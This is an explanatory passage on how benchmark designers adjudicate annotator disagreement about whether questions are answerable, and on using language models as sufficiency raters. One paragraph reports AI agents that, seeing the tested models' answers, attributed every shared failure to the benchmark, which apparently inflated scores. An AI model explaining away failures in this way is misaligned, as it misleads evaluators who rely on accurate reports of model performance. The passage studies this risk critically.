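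In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive. Examiners repeated only 69% of their identifications on comparisons they had rated difficult.

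Retesting can show whether experts disagree because they have different standards or because they waver over borderline cases. Suppose two examiners judge the same poor fingerprint several times. If one always accepts it as sufficient for an identification and the other never does, each is consistent, but they never agree with each other. If instead both accept it 60% of the time at random, each repeats an earlier verdict 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and they agree with each other just as often.

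On 197 prints where the examiners had not been unanimous about whether the print was good enough, they contradicted their own earlier verdict 16.7% of the time and one another 24.8% of the time. They disagreed with themselves about two-thirds as often as they disagreed with one another, which suggests that much of the apparent conflict between examiners was inconsistency within each of them.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, gave 170 fingerprint examiners 22 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 320 pairs that included many borderline ones. The examiners marked the matching minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits) and then gave their decision. They disagreed about whether to make an identification on 61% of the pairs that came from the same finger.

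Examiners usually made an identification when they marked more than about seven matching minutiae, and almost never did when they marked fewer. However, they often marked different numbers of minutiae on the same pair, so this threshold is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it appears. A statistical model based on an examiner's own count mispredicted 6% of the examiner's decisions, whereas a model based on a colleague's count mispredicted 20%. For a 90% chance of an identification, the examiner's own count had to reach 10, but a colleague's count had to reach 17.

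The examiners therefore seem to have differed more in how much evidence they saw than in how much they required. In 42% of the inconclusive decisions on matching pairs, they had marked no matching minutiae. So even people who read the question the same way and agree on how much evidence is enough can disagree because they interpret the evidence differently, as the legal experts did on three of the PrivacyQA questions.

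A numerical rule didn't make examiners noticeably stricter. The ten who followed a rule requiring at least 12 matching minutiae identified 69% of the matching pairs, compared with 62% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They marked exactly 12 minutiae much more often than 11, while the others marked 7 much more often than 6. Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners may reach a preliminary decision early and that this influences what they mark. Ten examiners are a small group, but benchmarks that ask annotators to write down their reasons may have a similar problem, since an annotator may settle on a label first and then find reasons that satisfy the rule.

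### Can "inconclusive" be a mistake?

An examiner can avoid false identifications and false exclusions by calling every hard comparison inconclusive. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that calling a comparison inconclusive can be an error if the prints contain enough information for a conclusion. They proposed that a panel of independent experts, or the consensus among the participants in a study, should determine which comparisons are inconclusive.

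*How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) describes examiners as setting one threshold for identification and another for exclusion, and leaving everything in between undecided. Moving the thresholds apart produces fewer errors but leaves more cases undecided. According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026), almost half of the responses in one proficiency test for firearms examiners were inconclusive. A professional report on such tests calls for corrective action when these responses are inappropriate, but gives no criteria for judging when they are.

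Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision cannot be incorrect because, unlike an identification or exclusion, it makes no claim about where the prints came from. It can still be inappropriate if the examiner didn't follow the method's criteria for reaching a conclusion. They also object to treating agreement among experts as a measure of accuracy, since measuring agreement involves no comparison with the truth.

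To reveal excessive caution, they propose publishing how often each of the three decisions occurs for matching and for non-matching pairs. As an example, they compare two invented methods that both have a 1% rate of false identifications and a 1% rate of false exclusions. The first method is inconclusive for 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching pairs, and the second has these figures reversed. An inconclusive result is therefore evidence against a match under the first method and evidence for a match under the second, a difference that can't be seen from the error rates alone.

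The treatment of inconclusive decisions also changes published error rates. In a study of handwriting examiners by Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 114 of 3,713 decisions (3.1%) wrongly attributed samples by different people to the same writer. Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that including inconclusive decisions in the total effectively counts them as correct. Without them, the rate is 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they didn't count inconclusive decisions as correct when calculating the rates of correct conclusions either.

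Although the two sides dispute the word "error", both accept that an examiner can withhold a conclusion without good reason. They differ mainly over whether a consensus of experts can establish that this has happened. Dror and Scurich's position is strongest where sufficiency can be tested independently. In TreeCut, for example, the equations determine whether a price follows from the information given, so a model that abstains on an answerable puzzle has clearly made a mistake. But many benchmarks rely solely on their annotators' collective judgement, and the objection by Swofford and colleagues applies to them. A false abstention rate based on such labels measures how often a model abstains on questions the annotators consider answerable, and the annotators may be wrong.

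### Disagreement and the correct label

An item can have a correct label even when annotators disagree about it. The article on *Independence Day*, for example, contains the actress's name whether or not annotators notice it. Showing annotators the passages their colleagues relied on quickly reveals such oversights, because someone who has missed a sentence will usually admit the mistake.

Annotators who see the same passages and still disagree may be interpreting the question differently. Suppose a policy fully explains which companies receive a user's contact details but never mentions messages from other users. "Who can contact me through the app" is then answerable if "who" means companies and unanswerable if it means other users. Each label is correct for its reading, so the question has no single correct label until the benchmark specifies a reading or a rule for labelling ambiguous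 questions. The benchmark also has to specify a standard of evidence, because an expert who accepts the company's promise about DNA information and one who rejects it can both be applying their own standards correctly.

Even when annotators read a question the same way and apply the same standard of evidence, an item may not have one correct label. "Almost certain" has no sharp boundary, and some evidence will be borderline. If careful annotators who understand the task reverse their own verdicts a few months later, without having overlooked anything, another annotator is unlikely to find a fact they missed. For such an item, recording how the judgements split is more informative than choosing either label.

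## Turning several judgements into one label

Most benchmarks store a single label for each item, even if the annotators disagreed about it. Suppose five annotators read a dog's ten-page veterinary record and judge whether it contains enough information to work out her prednisone dose at 5 mg/kg. The only weight recorded for her, on page 7, is 10 kg from eight months ago. Three annotators say the question is answerable and two say it isn't. The final label depends on adjudication, the procedure that turns their judgements into one label for scoring.

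| Procedure | Rule | Result for the 3–2 item |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The label with more votes wins | Answerable |
| Minimum number of votes | Two of five votes are enough for "answerable" | Answerable |
| Most cautious vote | One vote is enough for "unanswerable" | Unanswerable |
| Unanimity | Only items without disagreement stay in the benchmark | Removed |
| Discussion | The annotators talk until they agree | Depends on why they disagreed |
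| Expert ruling | A specialist decides | Depends on the specialist |
| Soft label | The benchmark keeps the split | 60% answerable, 40% unanswerable |

The votes don't show why two people dissented. They may have skimmed past page 7, or seen the weight and thought it too old to rely on. Any rule that only counts votes treats these two cases alike.

### Majority vote

Suppose each annotator is right about 80% of items and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

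0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The same calculation for five annotators gives 94.2%.

These figures are averages over easy and hard items. When five annotators split 3–2, two votes on each side cancel out and leave one. If answerable and unanswerable items are equally common, the majority is then right only 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator. A 5–0 vote is right 99.9% of the time. Extra annotators therefore help most on items where the first few disagreed.

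The gain shrinks when annotators make the same mistakes, and disappears if they share all of them. Suppose that every annotator gets the same 10% of items wrong, and that each independently gets 89% of the rest right, which again makes 80% overall. A majority of three is now right 87% of the time and a majority of five 89%, and no panel can exceed 90%. Shared mistakes occurred in Natural Questions, where every annotator missed the answers to some items.

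A majority vote can be less reliable than a single annotator. If the crucial sentence is so hard to spot that each of five annotators, working independently, has only a 40% chance of finding it, a majority will find it 32% of the time.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A simple vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each person is without knowing any of the right answers. They applied it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. For answerability labels, it works as follows:

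1. For each item, take the share of annotators who called it answerable as a first estimate of the probability that it is. The item about the dog starts at 0.6.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall share of answerable items and two error rates for each annotator, one for answerable items and one for unanswerable items. For each of the two dissenters, the dog item counts as 0.6 of an answerable item judged wrongly and 0.4 of an unanswerable item judged rightly.
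3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is answerable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an item is answerable are the odds for items in general, multiplied by one factor for each annotator:

factor = (probability of this vote if the item is answerable) / (probability of this vote if it is unanswerable)

Suppose half of all items are answerable, and three of five annotators call a particular item answerable. Those three are lenient and call 90% of answerable items answerable, but also 50% of unanswerable ones. The two dissenters label 90% of each kind correctly. The odds that the item is answerable are then (0.9/0.5)³ × (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.07, so it has only a 7% chance of being answerable even though most annotators said it was.

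Suppose instead that the majority label 90% of both kinds of item correctly, while the dissenters skim, calling half of the answerable items unanswerable but labelling 95% of the unanswerable ones correctly. The same 3–2 vote then gives a 99.5% chance that the item is answerable.

The method needs annotators who have judged many of the same items, and it assumes that their mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. It estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others. If three annotators always accept old weights and two always reject them, the calculation will probably treat the stricter pair as error-prone, even though they are consistently applying a different standard. The method is therefore better at correcting for carelessness than at settling disputes about the task.

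### Requiring fewer votes for an answer

An annotator who finds an answer can point to it, but an annotator who reports no answer may have missed one. This is a reason to require more votes for "no answer" than for "answer".

For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) had experts check 200 of the dataset's Finnish and Russian items. Annotators were right 85% of the time when they marked "no answer" and 92% of the time when they marked a passage as the answer. Clark and colleagues report that all of the wrong "no answer" marks were missed answers, which is true almost by definition. The difference in error rates, 15% against 8%, is more informative. The two kinds of mark may differ even more in how often they are wrong about whether an answer exists, because some of the 8% could be wrong passages chosen from articles that contain the answer elsewhere.

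TyDi QA uses an ordinary majority of three annotators. Natural Questions has five annotators judge each test item, and if at least two mark an answer, a system has to give one to get credit. "No answer" therefore needs four votes out of five. SQuAD 2.0 also leans slightly towards answering, because it breaks ties that way.

The table shows how different thresholds would perform if each of five annotators had a 40% chance of finding a well-hidden answer and a 5% chance of marking an answer where none exists.

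| Votes needed for "answerable" | Hidden answers recognised | Unanswerable items mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 23% |
| 2 | 66% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.1% |

Two votes look like a good compromise, and a study in Natural Questions supports that choice. The study took 139 items on which one annotator had marked a passage as the answer and collected 24 more annotations for each. Four experts judged the original answers independently, then met to agree on a verdict. They classed 59% as correct, 10% as wrong, and 31% as "correct (but debatable)", meaning that a reasonable person could accept the answer or reasonably doubt it.

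Where at least 40% of the 25 annotators had marked some answer, 93% of the original answers were correct or debatable. Below 40%, about a third were wrong and the rest were still acceptable, though there were only 17 answers in this group. The study can't show how often a unanimous "no answer" is wrong, because it included only items where an initial annotator had found an answer.

Much of the disagreement in the middle of the range was over debatable answers rather than oversights. When asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 14 of the 25 annotators chose some version of "to the lungs". Another six wanted a more precise phrase about the pulmonary valve and arteries, and five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. Presumably at least some of those five had seen the lungs mentioned but wanted more detail.

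Accepting an answer on one annotator's vote would be risky. *TyDi QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering languages of West Asia and North Africa, gives the example of a question about when Ukraine adopted its first constitution. The article mentions only that 28 June is Constitution Day. One of three annotators marked that date as the answer, and the majority rule discarded it. Another example is the question of how many types of acid there are, where the article divides acids into two main groups. Two annotators answered "two" and the third found no answer. The rule discarded the third judgement, although someone could reasonably doubt that two main groups are the same as two types.

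### The most cautious vote

Designers who want to remove bad items may discard an item if a single annotator objects to it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real software and hidden tests check whether the fixes work. Judging whether a task description is underspecified is much like labelling answerability, because in both cases the annotator must decide whether the information given is enough to determine what a right response must do.

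For example, one description says that a function ignores one of its arguments. The hidden test requires a warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the description, so a model could make a sensible repair and still fail.

Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified its description was, and again for whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task with a 2 or 3. By this rule, 38.3% of tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks for these or other serious problems, and acknowledges that the filter was probably overzealous. Using the most severe rating removes more sound tasks but misses fewer flawed ones. If annotators' mistakes are independent and each wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, at least one of three will object to 27% of them.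 If each misses 40% of flawed tasks, all three will miss only about 6%.

Many flawed tasks nevertheless got through. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the 500 tasks in the final benchmark were flawed, basing this partly on the fact that three people had checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious faults in the tests or the description. By that count, at least 16% of the benchmark was flawed, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

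In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for something the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults. All three original developers had passed every one of these tasks. Some may have missed the same mismatch for the same reason, for instance because it is hard to notice without watching a good solution fail.

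OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a further audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and confirmed 200 as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task, who escalated their disagreements, confirmed 249. The proportion of broken tasks is therefore 27% or 34%, depending on the review procedure.

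Cautious voting removes even more if the judges apply different criteria. *PAIChecker* (2026) compares two automated audits of the same 644 coding tasks. One used criteria from SWE-bench Verified and flagged 143 tasks, while the other checked whether each reference solution matched the problem description and flagged 281. Only 78 tasks were flagged by both, compared with about 62 expected by chance. Removing every task flagged by either audit would discard 54% of the tasks.

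Labelling a question unanswerable whenever one annotator objects causes more serious problems in an abstention benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified discards its flagged tasks, but an abstention benchmark keeps its unanswerable items and scores models on them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are unanswerable, and each of three annotators independently misses 20% of those and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest. If one vote is enough, 198 of the 200 are labelled correctly, but 217 answerable items are also labelled unanswerable, so only 48% of the "unanswerable" labels are correct. A majority vote raises this precision to 89%. Requiring all three votes raises it to 99%, but finds only 102 of the 200 unanswerable items.

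Some researchers avoid the choice by keeping only items on which everyone agreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) does this with two sets of coding tasks, and two of its authors then rechecked the remaining tasks, with a kappa of 0.928. Removing the disputed tasks makes such high agreement easier to reach. Requiring unanimity would remove 312 items in the example with 1,000 items, including almost half of the unanswerable ones. As in the RTE challenge, the removed items are likely to be the hard ones.

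### Discussion and expert rulings

Discussion lets annotators point out what others may have missed. In *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2024), Kim, Kim and colleagues used it to label RaCGEval, a set of 1,016 programming requests. Each request comes with descriptions of three functions from a software library, and the label indicates whether the descriptions are enough to fulfil all, part or none of the request. The researchers made many of the harder items by replacing a necessary function with a similar one, but sometimes the replacement also worked. Four programming experts labelled every item separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

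Two outside experts later labelled the items without seeing the results. Kappa was 0.74 across three sets of labels, the one the four original experts agreed on and one from each outsider. If all three sets had the same mix of categories, they matched about 84% of the time. This is useful for checking that the four experts hadn't settled on conventions only they understood. It doesn't measure how well the four agreed before their discussion, or whether the outsiders would have agreed less with a simple majority of the four experts' votes.

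Having an expert decide is quicker, particularly if the expert sees only disputed items. For *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024), Zhu, Gu and colleagues had three raters judge whether each of 500 retrieved texts was relevant to a question. The raters were unanimous on 351. A specialist examined the other 149 more carefully, which added only six texts to those considered relevant and raised their share from 30% to 31%. If six is a net figure, the specialist may have changed more labels than that, in both directions. Nobody rechecked the 351 unanimous texts, so any mistakes that all three raters shared remained.

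*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compares majority voting with discussion more directly. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease separately, then discussed their disagreements. A majority vote of their separate grades identified 88.1% of the cases they eventually classed as moderate or worse. They identified the other 11.9% only through discussion, which raised the severity of a grade more often than it lowered it. However, the comparison treats the grades agreed in discussion as correct, so it could not have shown discussion making a grade less accurate.

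Comparing separate panels is a fairer test, because two groups would not agree more after discussion if each had only settled on its own convention. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* reports that the majority votes of two panels of radiologists still often differed on several major findings in chest X-rays. Discussion brought the panels closer on most findings but not all, and usually settled disputes within two rounds. Counting a finding as present if any panel member saw it also produced high agreement between panels for some conditions. The radiologists disagreed about where to set thresholds and how to classify what they saw, but also because some of them missed findings, such as a subtle fracture. Someone who has seen the fracture can show it to the others, as with the weight on page 7.

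The choice of which items to recheck can also bias the results. In *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence*, three experts assessed photographs of dental braces by majority vote, with a discussion if all three differed. If their verdict conflicted with the verdict of the AI system being tested, an outside expert saw both and decided. This favours the system. For a yes/no judgement, every label the outside expert changes turns one of the system's errors into a success, and nobody reviews cases where the panel and the system made the same mistake. A benchmark that rechecks only the items a model got "wrong" would inflate the model's score in the same way. The expert should also review a random sample of the items the model got "right", without seeing its answers.

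### Keeping the split

A soft label records how the votes were distributed. Keeping that distribution is most justified if people still disagree however many of them judge an item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs of sentences. Raters used a sliding scale to show how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings formed two clusters. The average of such ratings can fall between the clusters, at a value that few people chose.

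For part of their 2020 dataset, ChaosNLI, Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal chose over 3,000 sentence pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had supported the winning label, and collected 100 new labels for each. The new annotators still disagreed on many pairs. On others a clear majority agreed, sometimes on a different label from the original. Because Nie and colleagues selected pairs on which annotators had already disagreed, the results overstate how common disagreement is, but they show that a 3–2 vote can come from an evenly divided population or from an unlucky sample of one that mostly agrees.

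Five votes are also too few to estimate a distribution well. If three of five annotators call an item answerable, the share of the wider population who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. With 60 votes out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70%.

Researchers can score abstention against soft labels by counting each item as partly unanswerable and partly answerable. Suppose four items are called unanswerable by 100%, 80%, 40% and 0% of annotators, and a model abstains on the first two. Its abstention recall is (1 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0), or 82%, and its false abstention rate is 0.2/(0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1), or 11%. The model agreed with the majority on every item, so hard labels would have given it 100% and 0%. Soft scores therefore need to be compared with the best achievable score, because disagreement among annotators will otherwise make a model look worse.

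Another method is to ask the model how likely an annotator is to call the item answerable and score its prediction. With a squared-error penalty, predicting 60% for the dog item gives an average penalty of 0.24, while predicting 100% gives 0.40. This rewards a model for predicting how divided people are. But it tests whether the model can predict people's opinions, which is different from deciding what to tell the dog's owner.

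The main objection to soft labels is that they preserve annotators' mistakes as well as their views. If the two dissenters never saw page 7, "40% unanswerable" reflects an oversight rather than a minority opinion about old weights, and a model that abstained would get partial credit for repeating it. A better soft label would come from a second round of voting, after everyone has seen the passages the others relied on. Storing the votes from both rounds would show which disagreements disappeared.

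### Finer categories

Annotators may also disagree because two labels are too few to express their judgements. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), by Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, introduced DRUID, a set of 5,490 pairs of claims and evidence from the web. Annotators could mark relevant evidence as supporting or refuting a claim, or choose one of four kinds of "insufficient": leaning towards support, leaning towards refutation, contradictory or neutral.

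These categories separate cases that a single "unanswerable" label would merge. An annotator who thinks the dog's old weight makes 50 mg likely but not certain could choose "insufficient but leaning towards support" for that dose. An annotator who found two conflicting weights would choose "contradictory".

More categories also create more boundaries on which annotators can disagree. The instructions for DRUID use the example claim "Hate speech is not protected by the first amendment." Evidence that it "is not protected in most situations" counts as leaning towards support, while evidence that it "is protected in some situations" counts as leaning towards refutation. Yet the two are compatible, and a reader of the first would normally infer the second. A strict reader could also say that protection in some situations refutes the claim outright. DRUID's annotators agreed fairly well overall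 (0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but agreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on which website the claims came from.

### Which procedure for which disagreement

If annotators have overlooked something, the best remedy is to show them the passage and let them vote again. If this is too expensive, a low threshold for "answerable" partly corrects for missed answers, and Dawid and Skene's method can give less weight to annotators who often miss them. Neither helps if everyone has missed the same sentence, so a new reader also needs to check a sample of the unanimous items.

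When instructions are unclear, annotators need a ruling that applies to every similar item, which can come from an expert or a discussion. They then have to relabel all the earlier items it affects, including those they agreed on, because those were also labelled under the unclear rule.

If annotators read the question differently, the designers can reword it or make a separate item for each reading. A soft label is useful if the designers want to record how common each reading is.

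When annotators disagree because they apply different standards of evidence, the designers have to set one standard based on the stakes. An expert can then apply it, and a soft label or a finer category can mark the cases that remain borderline. For the dog's record, the designers might decide that a weight is good enough if it is less than a year old and the dog was fully grown at the time. The question would then be answerable for an adult dog, even if four of the five annotators had judged it unanswerable.

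## Language models as annotators of answerability

All of these procedures assume that several people have judged each item, which is hard to arrange when every retrieval system supplies its own contexts. Kochergin and Konovalov needed labels for 4,290 contexts of five documents each. At three minutes per context, labelling them would take one annotator about 215 hours, or a panel of three about 640 hours in total. They called labelling every context by hand infeasible and, like many researchers now, used language models instead.

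### The sufficient-context rater

Researchers usually give a model a definition of sufficiency, a question and its context, and ask whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. They compare a sample of the model's labels with human labels and, if the two agree well enough, use the model to label the rest.

Joren and colleagues built a widely used rater of this kind. Their prompt includes the date of the question and instructs the model to list the smaller questions it must settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. The model answers these, explains its conclusion and outputs 1 if the context is sufficient or 0 if it is insufficient. In the prompt's one worked example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The context is sufficient because it identifies the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives the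 Board's years of operation as 1963 to 2001.

They tested several methods on 115 hand-labelled items, chosen to be difficult.

| Method | Uses the reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without the example | No | 87.0% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Search for the answer's wording | Yes | 80.9% |

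These results are from 2024, and the best is 107 correct out of 115, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87 to 96%. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini wrongly rejected 4 of 62 sufficient contexts and wrongly accepted 4 of 53 insufficient ones. These error rates are low, but they matter more when insufficient contexts are rare. If only 5% of contexts were insufficient, roughly the share that phi-4 labeled insufficient for Kochergin and Konovalov's strongest retriever, only 43% of Gemini's "insufficient" labels would be correct.

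The paper thanks four people for annotating data, but its account of the 115 items doesn't give an agreement rate or explain how the annotators settled disputes. Pairs of annotators for Natural Questions agreed on answerability only 79% of the time. If a model can match human labels 93% of the time, the items were probably clearer than those in Natural Questions, or the annotators had already resolved the difficult ones.

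The rater's labels on MuSiQue are a reason for caution. Joren and colleagues used 500 questions from its answerable portion, where the 20 paragraphs supplied should contain every fact needed. The rater labelled 55.4% of these contexts insufficient, far more than the 10% of labels that one of MuSiQue's creators disputed. The best model tested also correctly answered 61% of the questions whose contexts were labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues list both the models' prior knowledge and rater error as possible causes of such correct answers. The rater may often have failed to connect facts in different paragraphs, or applied a stricter rule about outside knowledge than MuSiQue's creators did.

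### Later tests

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran the same kind of rater with GPT-4o on eleven sets of benchmark items. Its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, and was 65% on MuSiQue's answerable questions. Some of the disagreements come from faulty benchmark labels. For example, the question of what teachers are at high risk for is labeled "insufficient" because an editor deleted a sentence about burnout. But the passage still names occupational stress as one of the hazards teachers face, which most readers would accept as an answer.

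Results also depend on how strict the standard of evidence is. Jain and Garimella's own method uses one model to identify missing information and another to check whether it is missing. When they told the checker to reject inferences, accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 69.5% to 84.1%. The same model can also apply different standards from one run to the next. Given that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, a model judged in one run that the context showed how much the band earned from the tour. In another run, it objected that the total might include other income, which is correct under the strict compatible-situations test.

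Recent studies comparing language models with human annotators have had mixed results. In *SkillPager* (2026), a model judged whether extracts from a set of instructions were enough to complete a task. Its verdicts matched human labels on 82.3% of 96 cases (kappa 0.65), with a confidence interval of about 73 to 89%. In half of these cases, the model's three runs had split 2–1, so agreement may be higher on ordinary cases. On the related task of judging whether a source supports a claim, three models in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims. Agreement was much lower in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), where older open models judged whether extracts from human-rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, and the comparison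 covered only 30 documents.

### The circularity argument

Even a rater that agrees well with people might be a poor choice for testing other language models. The argument goes as follows:

1. Abstention scores are meant to show whether a model notices that information is missing.
2. A language model decides which contexts have information missing.
3. Language models tend to overlook the same gaps.
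4. So when the tested model overlooks a gap, the labeller will often have overlooked it too and called the context sufficient.
5. The test then doesn't count the model's unsupported answer as a failure to abstain.

Suppose 100 contexts are insufficient, and a model abstains on 70 of them and misses the gap in the other 30, so its true recall is 70%. The labeller misses 20 gaps and labels the other 80 contexts correctly. If its misses are unrelated to the model's, the model abstains on about 56 of those 80, and measured recall is still about 70%. If the labeller's 20 misses all fall among the model's 30, measured recall is 70/80, or 87.5%. In this worst case, a model with true recall R and a labeller that misses a share m of the gaps produce a measured recall of R/(1 − m).

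The first premise describes the purpose of the test, and the second is true of any benchmark that a model labels without human checks, so only the third needs evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. However, this measures how often models make the same mistake when both are wrong. A yes/no sufficiency verdict has only one possible wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often models are wrong about the same items.

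Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that for textual entailment, a task close to judging sufficiency. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives the panel the statistical value of about two independent votes:

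9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Some of these "errors" may reflect a defensible standard shared by the models but not the annotators, since the pairs came from a dataset that concentrates on disputed cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small study of human-rights cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked the tested settings similarly, but even the best judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores.

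Models may also favour other models from their own family. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. A rater given only a question and its context, without the tested model's response, can't favour a familiar writing style, but it can still favour a related model if both overlook the same missing information.

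This protection disappears if the rater sees the responses. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, used AI agents to label 135 contexts about financial regulation. The agents could see the reference answer and several tested models' answers. They examined all 16 items that two models had both failed and attributed every failure to the benchmark. On the 98 items they labelled fully sufficient, seven of eleven models scored 100%. Labellers who know which items the models failed can easily explain away real failures, and no human independently validated the labels. The agents may still have been right about the 16, since some of the retrieved notices plainly had the wrong date.

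### Recognising a gap and acting on it

One reply to the circularity argument is that a model may identify missing information when asked about it directly, yet still answer the question when asked to. Joren and colleagues' results support this. As a rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro identified 49 of 53 insufficient contexts (92%). When asked to answer the questions, apparently on the same items, it abstained on only 50% of those with insufficient context. Li and Gu's finding that two sentences in a prompt sharply raised abstention also supports the reply.

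If Gemini had answered every question whose gap it missed as a rater, the worst-case formula would put its apparent recall at 0.50/0.925, or 54%, instead of 50%. Because the sample is small, its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, which would raise the apparent recall to 61%. Either figure would still show that Gemini answers far too often. Shared oversights distort the results more seriously for a model that rarely fails, because a true recall of 90% could appear as 97%, hiding most of the failures.

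### Labellers that see the answer

Another reply is that the labeller can have information that the tested model lacks. Kochergin and Konovalov gave their labellers the reference answer, so the labellers only had to check whether the documents supported it. This should help them detect gaps, because they have a specific fact to look for.

Seeing the reference answer may also make labellers lenient. Suppose the reference answer to the prednisone question is 50 mg, and the vet's notes describe the dog as "about the size of a small terrier". A labeller who knows that the dose is 50 mg may infer that the dog weighs 10 kg and call the notes sufficient. A labeller who doesn't know the answer would be more likely to notice that small terriers vary in weight.

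A reference answer can also make a labeller too strict. In the benchmark that Hu and colleagues audited, one reference answer gave an outdated tax amount, while the retrieved law gave the current one. A labeller looking for the old figure would call the context insufficient, even though it answers the question.

Studies of answer grading suggest that models can be more lenient or stricter than people. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave a student-policy assistant an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave it 1.24. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%. Neither study isolates the effect of seeing the reference answer. To measure it, researchers could have the same model label the same contexts with and without the reference answer, then compare both sets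 of labels with those of people who haven't seen it.

### Several models, controls and human samples

A common safeguard is to use labellers from several model families, but their errors overlap too much for this to help a great deal. If two labellers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the gaps, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each miss 20% of the gaps and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both miss 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found such a drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of measurement it rose slightly.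 These figures come from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, but errors in the models' written verdicts were correlated to a similar degree.

A majority vote of several models does not necessarily beat the best single model. The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three language models never beat the best single judge. On health criteria, the three models repeated another model's errors 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

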